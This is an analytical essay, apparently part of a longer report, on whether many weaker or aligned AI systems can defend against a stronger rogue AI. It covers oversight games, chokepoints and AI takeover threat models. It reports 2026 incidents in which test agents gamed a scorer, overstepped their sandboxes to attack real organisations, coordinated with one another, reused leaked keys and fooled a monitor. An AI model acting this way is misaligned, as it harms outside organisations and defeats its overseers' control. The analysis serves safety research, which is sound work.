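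Having many systems helps in a different way when the job is to watch many places at once. Suppose an intruder enters one of 10,000 machines at random. A frontier model that detects 90% of intruders, but that the defender can afford to run on only 100 machines, has a 0.9% chance of catching this one. A cheap model that detects 20% of intruders and runs on every machine has a 20% chance. Running a model on more machines also produces more false alarms, but if the cheap model raises one per machine every 1,000 days, the defender gets ten a day across the network, few enough for a better model or a person to check.

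### Exchange rates between numbers and capability

The best early measurements come from board games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The models learned by playing against themselves, and during a game they could use extra compute to search possible moves. A model trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. A model trained with less compute could therefore match a stronger one by searching more, but only up to a point, because each model's rating eventually levelled off however much it searched.

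Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. This resembles a lottery in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player's chance of winning that lottery equals its share of the total compute, and ten small players who pool their draws do as well as one large player with the same total. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a slightly steeper relationship in Jones's data. Its analysis implies that strength in Hex grows as compute to the power of about 1.3, which corresponds to m = 1.3 in Tullock's formula. At that value, a player with 90% of the compute would win about 95% of the time.

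The lottery gives a very different result if the weaker side can't draw the highest numbers. Suppose the stronger model draws numbers between 0 and 100, and the weaker one between 0 and 90. With ten draws, the stronger model has a 65% chance of getting at least one number above 90, and then the weaker side loses even if it has a million draws.

Language models also do better with more compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures models' time horizons, the length of cyber tasks they complete 80% of the time, under different token limits. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. With 20 times as many tokens, the weaker model thus outperformed the frontier. AISI had estimated that cyber horizons double every 4.7 months. At that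 rate, the weaker model's sixfold gain equals about a year of progress.

But the weaker model gained from longer attempts, and many short attempts may not help as much. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with dividing it among several shorter ones. Dividing the tokens worked best on questions that a model could answer without tools, and worst on tasks where each action changes what the model has to work with next, such as editing a program. Tracing an intruder through a network is much more like editing a program than like answering a question.

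AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, described earlier, is an extreme case. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts with 10 million tokens each would all have failed, while one attempt with the same 100 million might have succeeded. More generally, AISI finds that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work.

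A team of agents could get around this by continuing one another's work from notes. McFadyen and colleagues let a single model do something similar, replacing its earlier text with a summary whenever the text grew too long. In the redundancy model, the collaboration cost includes what several agents lose by working this way. That loss matters more here than the number of agents.

### Where the weaker model stops

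The attack simulation is the clearest sign that models differ in more than speed. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If attempts are independent, a model that finishes 60% of the time has a 94% chance of finishing at least once in three attempts.

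Opus 4.6 may have had some chance of finishing, even though it failed all ten times. A model with a 20% chance per attempt would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. But luck is a poor explanation for the difference between Opus 4.6 and the later Mythos Preview. If the two had been equally likely to finish, the chance of Mythos Preview having all six successes would be about 1 in 185.

Some steps also seem to be much harder than others. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at its first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its attempts, and one that averaged 22 steps would finish about 46%. Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview both finished less often than that, although ten attempts each is too few to be sure. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2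 lacked a particular skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Either way, more copies would probably have stalled in the same place.

A model that seems stuck at this limit may still get further with a larger compute budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on this simulation and an industrial one, and found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute, with no plateau. If that trend continued, each equal gain would require multiplying the budget by the same factor again.

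When a weaker model is cheap to run, it matters whether its chance of finishing is zero or just small. A full attempt cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, but DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that got less far, cost $1.19 at its developer's advertised price. If DeepSeek V4-Pro had a 1% chance of finishing per attempt, the price of one Opus attempt would buy 71 independent DeepSeek attempts, with a 51% chance that at least one would finish. Ordinary testing would probably miss a 1% chance, because a model with that chance fails all of its first ten attempts 90% of the time.

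In a real network, however, each attempt could expose the attacker. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of staying hidden through 70 failures is less than 0.1%. AISI's simulation doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so it overstates what a weak attacker could gain by repetition. It also tests only attack, not defence, so it can't show whether a weaker model would have stopped Mythos Preview.

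### Weaker models that guard stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested defence more directly. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. For general ability, they used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then estimated how often a guard would win against an opponent rated 400 points higher, whose answers people would prefer by ten to one:

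| Game | The guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one killer among them | Helps both, guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after two models argue | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Helps attackers much more | 10.0% |
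| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its developer in a role-play | Helps guards, hardly helps the AI | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is unimpressive, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other three games, the weaker guard usually loses.

Mafia is the closest thing here to a test of many weaker systems against a stronger one. Five villagers vote each day on whom to remove, while the killer removes one of them each night. In the estimate, the weaker models still did badly despite having five players on their side. In Backdoor Code, each guard judged a program five times and the majority decided. But Engels and colleagues didn't vary the number of villagers or judgments, so their results can't show how many more guards would make up for a 400-point gap.

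The estimates extend well beyond the games the models played. Only 274 points separated the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, from the strongest, a version of ChatGPT-4o from early 2025. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest attackers succeeded barely more than half the time against the weakest guards. Stronger attackers wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect. The 10% estimate assumes that the overall trend in wins continues, which it might not. The Wargames result also depends on role-play, in which another language model decided after five simulated months whether the AI had escaped.

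The estimates also cover chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, up to the system of concern. Every check has to succeed, so a chain can be less reliable than a single check. If guards and attackers of equal ability win equally often, a single check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point checks gives each a 24% chance of success, so both succeed 6% of the time. A chain helps when the game favours guards. If a guard can match an attacker rated 400 points higher, splitting the same gap into two checks raises the chance of success from 50% to 58%.

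Extra ability also stops helping once a player knows the best strategy. Engels and colleagues showed this in a simple counting game, where models above a certain rating all played about equally well. Cheap models would suit a defensive task of this kind, because each copy would perform as well as a copy of the frontier model.

Some defence of computer networks may come close to this. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers achieved success rates of 41–100% in simulated networks without defenders, and 0–55% once the researchers added AI defenders. A smaller model, alias2-mini, matched Opus 4.6 as a defender in most of the scenarios that compared them. On a simulated business network, it detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. The study found that good network monitoring mattered most in these encounters. A few scenarios can't establish a general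 exchange rate between weaker and stronger systems, but they show that the better general model isn't always the better defender.

Differences in the feedback defenders get help reconcile the results for guards and network defenders. AISI found that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, and may help less when feedback is late, unreliable or absent. A network defender can see whether a repair has blocked an intruder, but someone judging whether a stronger AI is secretly pursuing its own aims may learn the answer only after it attacks. Having many weaker systems is therefore a better substitute for capability after a rogue AI has revealed itself than while it is still pretending to be aligned.

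### When agents can disable one another

Two forces can also be equal on average without being equally dangerous. A thousand simple agents that each have a 1% chance of stealing one coin will take ten coins on average, and so will one advanced agent that has a 50% chance of stealing 20. But if losing 15 coins at once would bankrupt the victim, the advanced agent bankrupts the victim half the time, while the simple agents do so about 8% of the time. The average can therefore greatly understate the value of one very capable system to an attacker who needs a single decisive success.

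If agents can also disable one another, an early loss weakens a side for the rest of the fight. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, described this with two laws of combat during the First World War. Let D be the number of defenders and R the number of rogue agents, and let a and b be how quickly each defender and each rogue agent can disable opponents. Under the square law, every agent can attack any opponent, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are attacking it:

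dR/dt = −aD and dD/dt = −bR

The defenders win if aD² is greater than bR². The linear law applies when agents fight one at a time, or when each side has to search for the other. The defenders then win if aD is greater than bR.

The two laws give very different results when each rogue agent is much more effective than a defender. Against ten rogue agents, each 100 times as effective as a defender, the defenders need more than 1,000 agents under the linear law but just over 100 under the square law. With exactly 100 agents, they break even under the square law with only 9% of the two sides' combined effectiveness. In the redundancy model, the linear law matches a collaboration cost of 0 and the square law matches a cost of −1. A negative cost means that teamwork makes each agent more effective.

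The square law might fit two groups of software agents that know each other's accounts and machines and are racing to shut them down. It requires that all the defenders can act at once, which they can't if they all have to go through the same small security team. The linear law fits better if a bottleneck like this forces the agents to meet one at a time, or if both groups are hidden and searching for each other. Neither law fits well if a rogue AI hides while the defenders work in public.

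Both laws also assume that losses are permanent, but an operator can restart a deleted copy of a model within minutes if the weights and a working machine are available. Disabling copies therefore counts as attrition only if the other side also loses the machines, accounts or money it needs to replace them. If the weaker agents can't disable the stronger ones at all, a is zero, and the defenders lose under both laws however many there are.

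## When does control of a critical position matter more than size?

A weak agent can sometimes disable a much stronger one by controlling something it depends on. An engineer at a data centre would do worse than a frontier model at almost any intellectual task, but can cut the power to the servers it runs on. Neither compute share nor capability share captures this control.

The engineer's switch is a critical position. The value of such a position depends on whether its holder can see, block, change or shut down what passes through it or relies on it. A company that scans a bank's email can read each message and block it. The owner of an update server can change how a million machines behave, and a grid operator can shut off a city's power.

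The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) studied how governments use the power to see, which they call the "panopticon effect", and the power to block, which they call the "chokepoint effect". The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where one person could watch everybody else. One of Farrell and Newman's main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016, about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries used it to send over 6.5 billion messages a year.

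SWIFT carries instructions rather than money, so it would barely show up in a count of the world's financial assets. Yet according to Lawfare, the United States used intelligence from SWIFT after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to target organisations that funded terrorists. In 2012, the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks. Governments did the same to key Russian banks after Russia invaded Ukraine (Farrell and Newman, 2022, *Weak Links in Finance and Supply Chains are Easily Weaponized*).

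Governments usually use control of a critical position to get something in return. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A rogue AI could also bargain by threatening to black out a city, but the blackout itself might be its goal.

A hub is of little use to a government that lacks the authority to exploit it. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, but Farrell and Newman argue that the European Union could control it only when all the member states agreed, because Europe's powers over finance were fragmented. The United States got more out of SWIFT because it had a Treasury office that could put pressure on foreign banks. On the internet, the United States could collect information from the American companies that handled much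 of the traffic, but it had no institutions for making them cut other countries off. Similarly, an aligned AI that is allowed to read a company's network logs but not to close accounts could see an intruder without being able to stop them.

Hubs often form without anyone planning a chokepoint. In the 1970s, the New York bank now called Citibank built its own messaging system. Other banks worried about becoming dependent on it, so some of them founded SWIFT as an alternative. Each bank that joined made SWIFT more useful to the next one, and by 1997 the European Commission had ruled that it held a monopoly. AI security could develop the same way. If one product is clearly the best, every company has a good reason to buy it, and whoever updates that product controls all of their defences.

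### Why weight and power differ

For example, suppose three cloud companies have 50%, 49% and 1% of their combined computing power, and agree to suspend a suspicious customer whenever companies with at least 51% of it vote to do so. No company can reach 51% alone. The largest can reach it with either of the others, but the two smaller ones together have only 50%.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures a voter's power by counting the winning combinations that would lose without that voter:

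| Winning combination | Combined votes | Members it would lose without |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Only the company with 50 |

The largest company is essential to three winning coalitions and each of the others to one, so their Banzhaf powers are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The company with 49% has no more power than the company with 1%. If the threshold rises from 51 to 52, the smallest company is no longer essential to any winning coalition, so its power falls to zero and the other two have half each.

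Someone with no compute can also have power. If a safety officer must approve every suspension, the officer is essential to all three winning combinations. The officer and the largest company then each have a Banzhaf power of 3/8, while the companies with 49% and 1% have 1/8 each.

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of voters as equally likely, which is rarely true of real companies. If the two largest companies always vote against each other, the company with 49% never affects the result, and the company with 1% decides it whenever the largest wants a suspension. The index also requires a known voting rule, and an attacker may not follow one.

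In a computer network, a single machine can matter as much as that safety officer. Suppose 100 security agents protect a company, and all take instructions from the same control server. If an attacker disables one agent, the other 99 keep working, but disabling the server cuts off instructions to all 100, even though the server is less than 1% of the machines.

In 2008, a ship's anchor severed two internet cables off the coast of Egypt. Farrell and Newman report that this shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. About 300 cables carried 97% of the traffic between continents, so the anchor had cut fewer than 1% of them.

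### Where the critical positions are

The positions that matter most to a contest between AI systems range from software permissions to military offices:

| Position | What its holder can do | What limits the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Software update channel | Change or disable every machine that installs the update | Customers can test or delay updates |
| Identity and permission system | Decide who can log in, and lock out everyone else | Separate emergency accounts |
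| Cloud administration | Suspend a customer, or cut off the chips it uses | Reaches only one company's data centres |
| Security monitoring | See attacks, or hide them from others | Watching alone stops nothing |
| Model weights | Run copies of a model, or alter the file they all load | Others may already have a copy |
| Chip supply | Decide who gets new chips | Existing chips keep running |
| Power grid | Shut down data centres and much else | Generators and batteries |
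| Military command | Order the use of force | People may refuse the order |

Identity systems are especially valuable because they often control other positions. Someone who can give any account any permission may be able to make themselves an administrator of the update channel, the cloud and the monitoring tools. A defender who counts the identity system and these three as four separate barriers will overestimate how much work an attacker has to do.

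Cloud administrators have more direct power, because they can cut off access to the rented chips that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on. Hackers can run their own programs on someone else's chips, but the owner can expel them once it notices the intrusion.

The value of monitoring depends on who does it. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) describes a hypothetical logistics AI that passes its safety tests and then hides copies of itself in connected systems. Standard checks miss the copies, but separate cybersecurity and monitoring systems detect unusual traffic and computing use, and human operators isolate the AI in time. A hypothetical case doesn't prove that such monitoring would work, but it illustrates why the monitoring should be independent, since the logistics AI could have hidden the evidence if it had also run the monitoring.

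Anyone who controls a developer's model weights can change the fraction of AI that is aligned, because altering the master file alters every copy that loads it afterwards. In Kokotajlo's world of ten minds, one successful break-in could turn a tenth of all AI from aligned to rogue. An attacker who only stole the weights would gain less, because they could run new copies but wouldn't control the developer's own.

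Chip supply is extremely concentrated, but cutting it off takes effect slowly. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It prints very fine patterns on silicon using extreme ultraviolet light machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia but not on TSMC. If all shipments of AI chips had stopped at the end of 2024, the world would have finished 2025 with about a third of the AI compute it actually had. A cutoff like this would matter greatly in a contest lasting years but would hardly affect an attack lasting a week.

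In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith argues that, other things equal, a misaligned AI would find automated factories, weapons and power grids much easier to control than ones that need human labour. He considers general-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing especially important, because an AI that controlled them could build many other things. Automation can therefore shift control of a critical position from people to software without any attack. For example, an army that replaces soldiers with drones also removes some of the people who could have refused an order.

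Barten and Martin give an extreme example of a captured weapon. An AI escapes, persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. From such cases they derive a "single domain theorem", which holds that an attacker who wins in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover defeats the whole defence. This is the weakest-link rule applied to takeovers, and it is true almost by definition. It is uncertain whether any one domain is sufficient, because a threat may fail if the people threatened can find and destroy the weapon.

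### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A well-known accident shows that a company can have wide reach without being large. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for intruders. On July 18, 2024, the company released a faulty update that crashed many of the Windows computers that received it. According to CrowdStrike's *To Our Customers and Partners*, the cause was a defect rather than a cyberattack, and the problem didn't affect Mac or Linux machines.

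Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* said that it halted airline services, disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, and was still causing problems the following week.

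The update affected under 1% of Windows machines but caused disproportionate disruption. Microsoft attributed this to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run many critical services. The failures were also clustered within companies. If they had struck Windows machines at random, an airline with 1,000 of them would have lost fewer than ten. But a company that buys security software usually installs it on most of its computers, so it could lose nearly all of them at once.

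Repairing the damage took far more work than causing it. CrowdStrike soon sent out a corrected file, but many affected machines couldn't download it because they couldn't start properly. Microsoft (2024) later said it had over 5,000 support engineers working around the clock. That is about one engineer for every 1,700 machines, so customers' own staff presumably made many of the repairs.

The outage is good evidence of how much disruption one update channel can cause. It is little help in judging how easily a rogue AI could take control of one, because CrowdStrike already had its customers' permission to change their machines, while an intruder would first have to get past CrowdStrike's own security. An intruder who succeeded could do worse than crash computers, which everybody notices. They might send an update that is harder to notice, one that leaves Falcon running but stops it from reporting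 certain attacks.

### Permission to defend

CrowdStrike could reach those machines because their owners had given it permission, which a far more capable AI might not have. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that this is one reason good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) could fail to stop bad ones. Byrnes also gives other reasons, including that attack may be easier than defence and that good AGIs may lack resources. But the lack of permission is particularly damaging to the balance-of-power argument, because it applies even if good AGIs are numerous, capable and well supplied with chips.

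An AI that wants to protect a power grid and an AI that wants to seize it would both ask for control of the grid. If people can't tell them apart, the cautious choice is to refuse both. The more damage an AI could do from a position, the stronger the case for refusing, so people may keep aligned AI out of the positions where it is most needed for defence.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He considers drastic alternatives, in which people forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, build an enormous defence system after an AGI-related catastrophe, or rely on friendly AGIs that are "non-corrigible", meaning that they don't let humans correct them. Such an AGI could defend people without permission, but they couldn't take back its powers if they had misjudged it. Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these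 plans successfully.

The law creates a similar problem even for an AI that people trust. Barten and Martin point out that a defensive AI that does what its owners intend must obey the law because its owners must. A security company's AI can defend the systems of the company's clients but may have few legal options on anyone else's. A police AI would have wider powers, but only in its own country and only after another AI had broken the law. An army or secret service could use AI abroad, but would risk starting a war.

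Suppose 1,000 companies have equal numbers of servers. An aligned AI protects 990 of the companies, and a rogue AI runs on the servers of the other ten. The aligned AI can block attacks on its clients, but it can't switch off the rogue AI unless the ten owners agree or the authorities step in. The owners might refuse because they don't believe their AI is dangerous, or even because they want it to take over. So aligned AI can't end the attack on its own, even though it has 99% of the servers.

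Obeying the law can also bring advantages. Barten and Martin note that a defensive AI may have legal access to money, staff and communication channels, and may have public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. It may not have to break into a rogue AI's servers if it can persuade the cloud company to suspend the account. Governments could also relax the rules for defensive AI, but Barten and Martin warn that looser rules might harm citizens and would be hard to pass while the public doesn't understand the danger.

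Another answer is that some defences need very little trust. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responds to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills people with engineered diseases. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then. He wasn't replying to Byrnes, but his example suggests a way around the trust problem, because a building's owner can install a filter without giving any AI control of the power grid, and can check that the filter works.

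Byrnes's objection is therefore strongest when a defence requires acting on other people's property, and weaker when owners can protect themselves. People can also grant permissions before an emergency. For example, a company could authorise a security AI to disconnect its servers for an hour if it detects an intruder, which limits the harm if the AI is wrong. Zuckerberg's proposal to give the government early access to new models is loosely similar. But Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's post, expects approaches like Barten and Martin's to work only against AI that can't yet plan and invent at a truly superhuman level. He thinks they would provide "months to years of improved safety".

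### Capturing positions and getting around them

A capable attacker can change who holds a critical position, so a list of holders may no longer be accurate after an attack. Carlsmith gives the example of a contractor called Bob, whose employer tries to stop him from stealing by not giving him access to the company's bank account. This fails if Bob can hack into the account, and his employer may not find out that he has. Even a switch with no network connection is usually controlled by a person, whom an attacker could deceive or blackmail.

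So positional control depends partly on capability. But an attacker's skill matters only relative to the defences it meets, and Carlsmith stresses that the attacker will face the defences of its own time, which AI may have strengthened.

Alternatives can make a critical position less valuable. Farrell and Newman observe that the international oil market has no single point of control, because buyers can choose among many suppliers. Using a chokepoint also encourages its victims to build alternatives. When Western countries threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT in 2014, Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". After the United States cut off the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains, China's government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chip makers.

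Such alternatives take a long time to build. Farrell and Newman find that established networks are hard to change in the short to medium term, because any member that leaves a hub loses a lot unless many others leave too. An attacker can therefore exploit a chokepoint that its victims would have removed given ten more years.

Backups also protect against some uses of a position better than others. Suppose a company has one update server and an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing it. If the company adds a second server that can do the same job, and the attacker's chances against the two are independent, the risks change as follows:

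| What the attacker wants | Chance with one server | Chance with two servers |
|---|---|---|
| Block all updates | 5% | 0.25% |
| Send out a malicious update | 5% | 9.75% |

To block updates, the attacker now has to capture both servers, but it can send a malicious update from either. The second server cuts the risk of blocking to a twentieth of what it was and almost doubles the risk of tampering. The company could reduce the risk of tampering by requiring both servers to approve each update, but then an attacker could block updates by capturing either one.

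A backup also has to differ from the thing it replaces. Two Windows servers that installed CrowdStrike's faulty update could have failed together, while a Linux server would have kept running.

Positional control is hard to use as a measure mainly because nobody has a complete list of critical positions. Farrell and Newman say that technical changes are making the internet's connections harder to map, and Carlsmith describes his own list of ways an AI might gain power as speculative and incomplete. A claim that aligned AI holds 95% of critical positions would therefore be a percentage of an unknown total, and it would count a national power grid and a small company's login system equally.

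Defenders could at least estimate how many critical positions they have missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 40 positions, another independently finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's positions, so it may have found about two-thirds of all critical positions, which implies a total of about 60. Together the teams found 50, so they missed about ten. The real number missed will be higher if both teams tend to overlook the same positions, as they might if they searched with the same AI model.

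## What did the cyber incidents of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked outside organisations' computers without being asked to. These incidents allow a comparison of the three measures in real attacks, based on how much compute the agents used, whether they were more capable than the defenders, which positions they reached, and who stopped them and from which position.

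The agents only partly fit the definition of rogue AI. They did things their principals hadn't authorised, but they did so to pass tests those principals had set.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and many agents assigned such targets looked for ways to cheat.

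Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

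Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for, though in both the goal was a passing score. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many could already produce the right answers but needed to avoid being disqualified for cheating.

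The attack needed very little compute. If each of the 1,200 agents had its own server with eight H100s, together they would have used 9,600 H100e, or 0.06% of the roughly 16 million operating at the end of 2025. This estimate is probably far too high, because one server can usually run many agents at once, but even ten times that amount would be under 1%. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's operating compute, and an optimistic count made that week would have counted all of it as aligned.

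The attackers probably had better AI than the defenders could use. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. Their requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that AISI had placed several months behind the frontier, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them finish in hours analysis that would usually have taken days.

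Stronger models existed, but the people who needed them couldn't use them. The weaker model was good enough partly because it could read a log of more than 17,000 actions that the attackers had left behind. Reading such a log is much easier than spotting an intruder who has not yet done anything.

The agents began their intrusion into Hugging Face with login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They then used flaws in how the company processed datasets to run commands on 41 of its production machines. OpenAI reports that they went from controlling one machine to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software. If the agents had altered those, the changes could have reached everyone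 who downloaded the affected files, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update reached its customers.

An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts first flagged the intrusion. Staff then closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, which they could do because they controlled those systems. But they couldn't switch off the attacking agents, and when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it didn't know which model the agents ran on.

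It is hard to say how much the defenders contributed to ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had already dropped sharply on July 12. Many agents' runs had ended by that morning, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The attack also wasn't producing anything useful about the scorer.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents weeks earlier than it did. On June 27, its staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the software service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. After an outage, OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, but the agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company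 missed or failed to act on. Staff stopped the test after another alert on July 19, and by July 25 they had halted all training and inference with the research model.

OpenAI had the strongest position throughout the attack because it owned or rented the machines the agents ran on. This did not help Hugging Face until someone at OpenAI realised what the agents were doing.

Control of a position can also outlast the agents that captured it. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless someone also changed the keys.

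### Who joined, and who investigated

The attack shows a problem with measuring the aligned fraction by counting agents. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were no more than 3.5% of the agents in the test. But of the 533 agents Wijk and colleagues looked at that were active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their peers. The overall share was low mainly because few agents found the board, so it doesn't show that the others would have refused.

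Kokotajlo's way of counting minds also needs a qualification, because the same weights can be safe or dangerous depending on the setting. Some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol were attacking a company while others were doing ordinary work for customers. The attacking copies had fewer safeguards and different instructions.

The attackers also had little trouble working together, although they sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The redundancy model assumes that rogue systems attack alone, which would have been wrong here.

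The investigators had to rely on AI because there was far too much material to read. They spent roughly $400,000 on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and although the investigators found no case of it lying, they couldn't rule that out. Defenders who count such a model as aligned capacity may be relying on the model they are investigating.

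### Single agents in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations in six of them (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had mistakenly left the connection open. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident from January, bringing the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

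Each run involved one copy of one model working for about 10 to 34 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the longest run would have cost $544 if it used a whole eight-chip server. Compute share does not help predict an attack that uses so little compute.

In the first three incidents, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which didn't require frontier-level capability. By late July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anyone able to try a weak password could have done some of this, so the defenders needed better passwords more urgently than better AI.

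One of these incidents depended on a position that neither the attacker nor the victim controlled. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was an automatic scanner that a security company used to check new packages for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems, although it hadn't known the company existed when it published the package.

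PyPI's security system removed the package. That protected people who had never heard of the attack, because PyPI controls what its users can download. But removing the package couldn't take back credentials that the model already had.

In another incident, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and this recognition never led it to stop.

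Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It later concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The reassessment also tested AI monitors, which matters for any plan to have AI monitor other AI. A monitor that read the models' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that the attack was only a simulation. Anthropic's new monitors, which are designed to block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

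### The maintainer who refused

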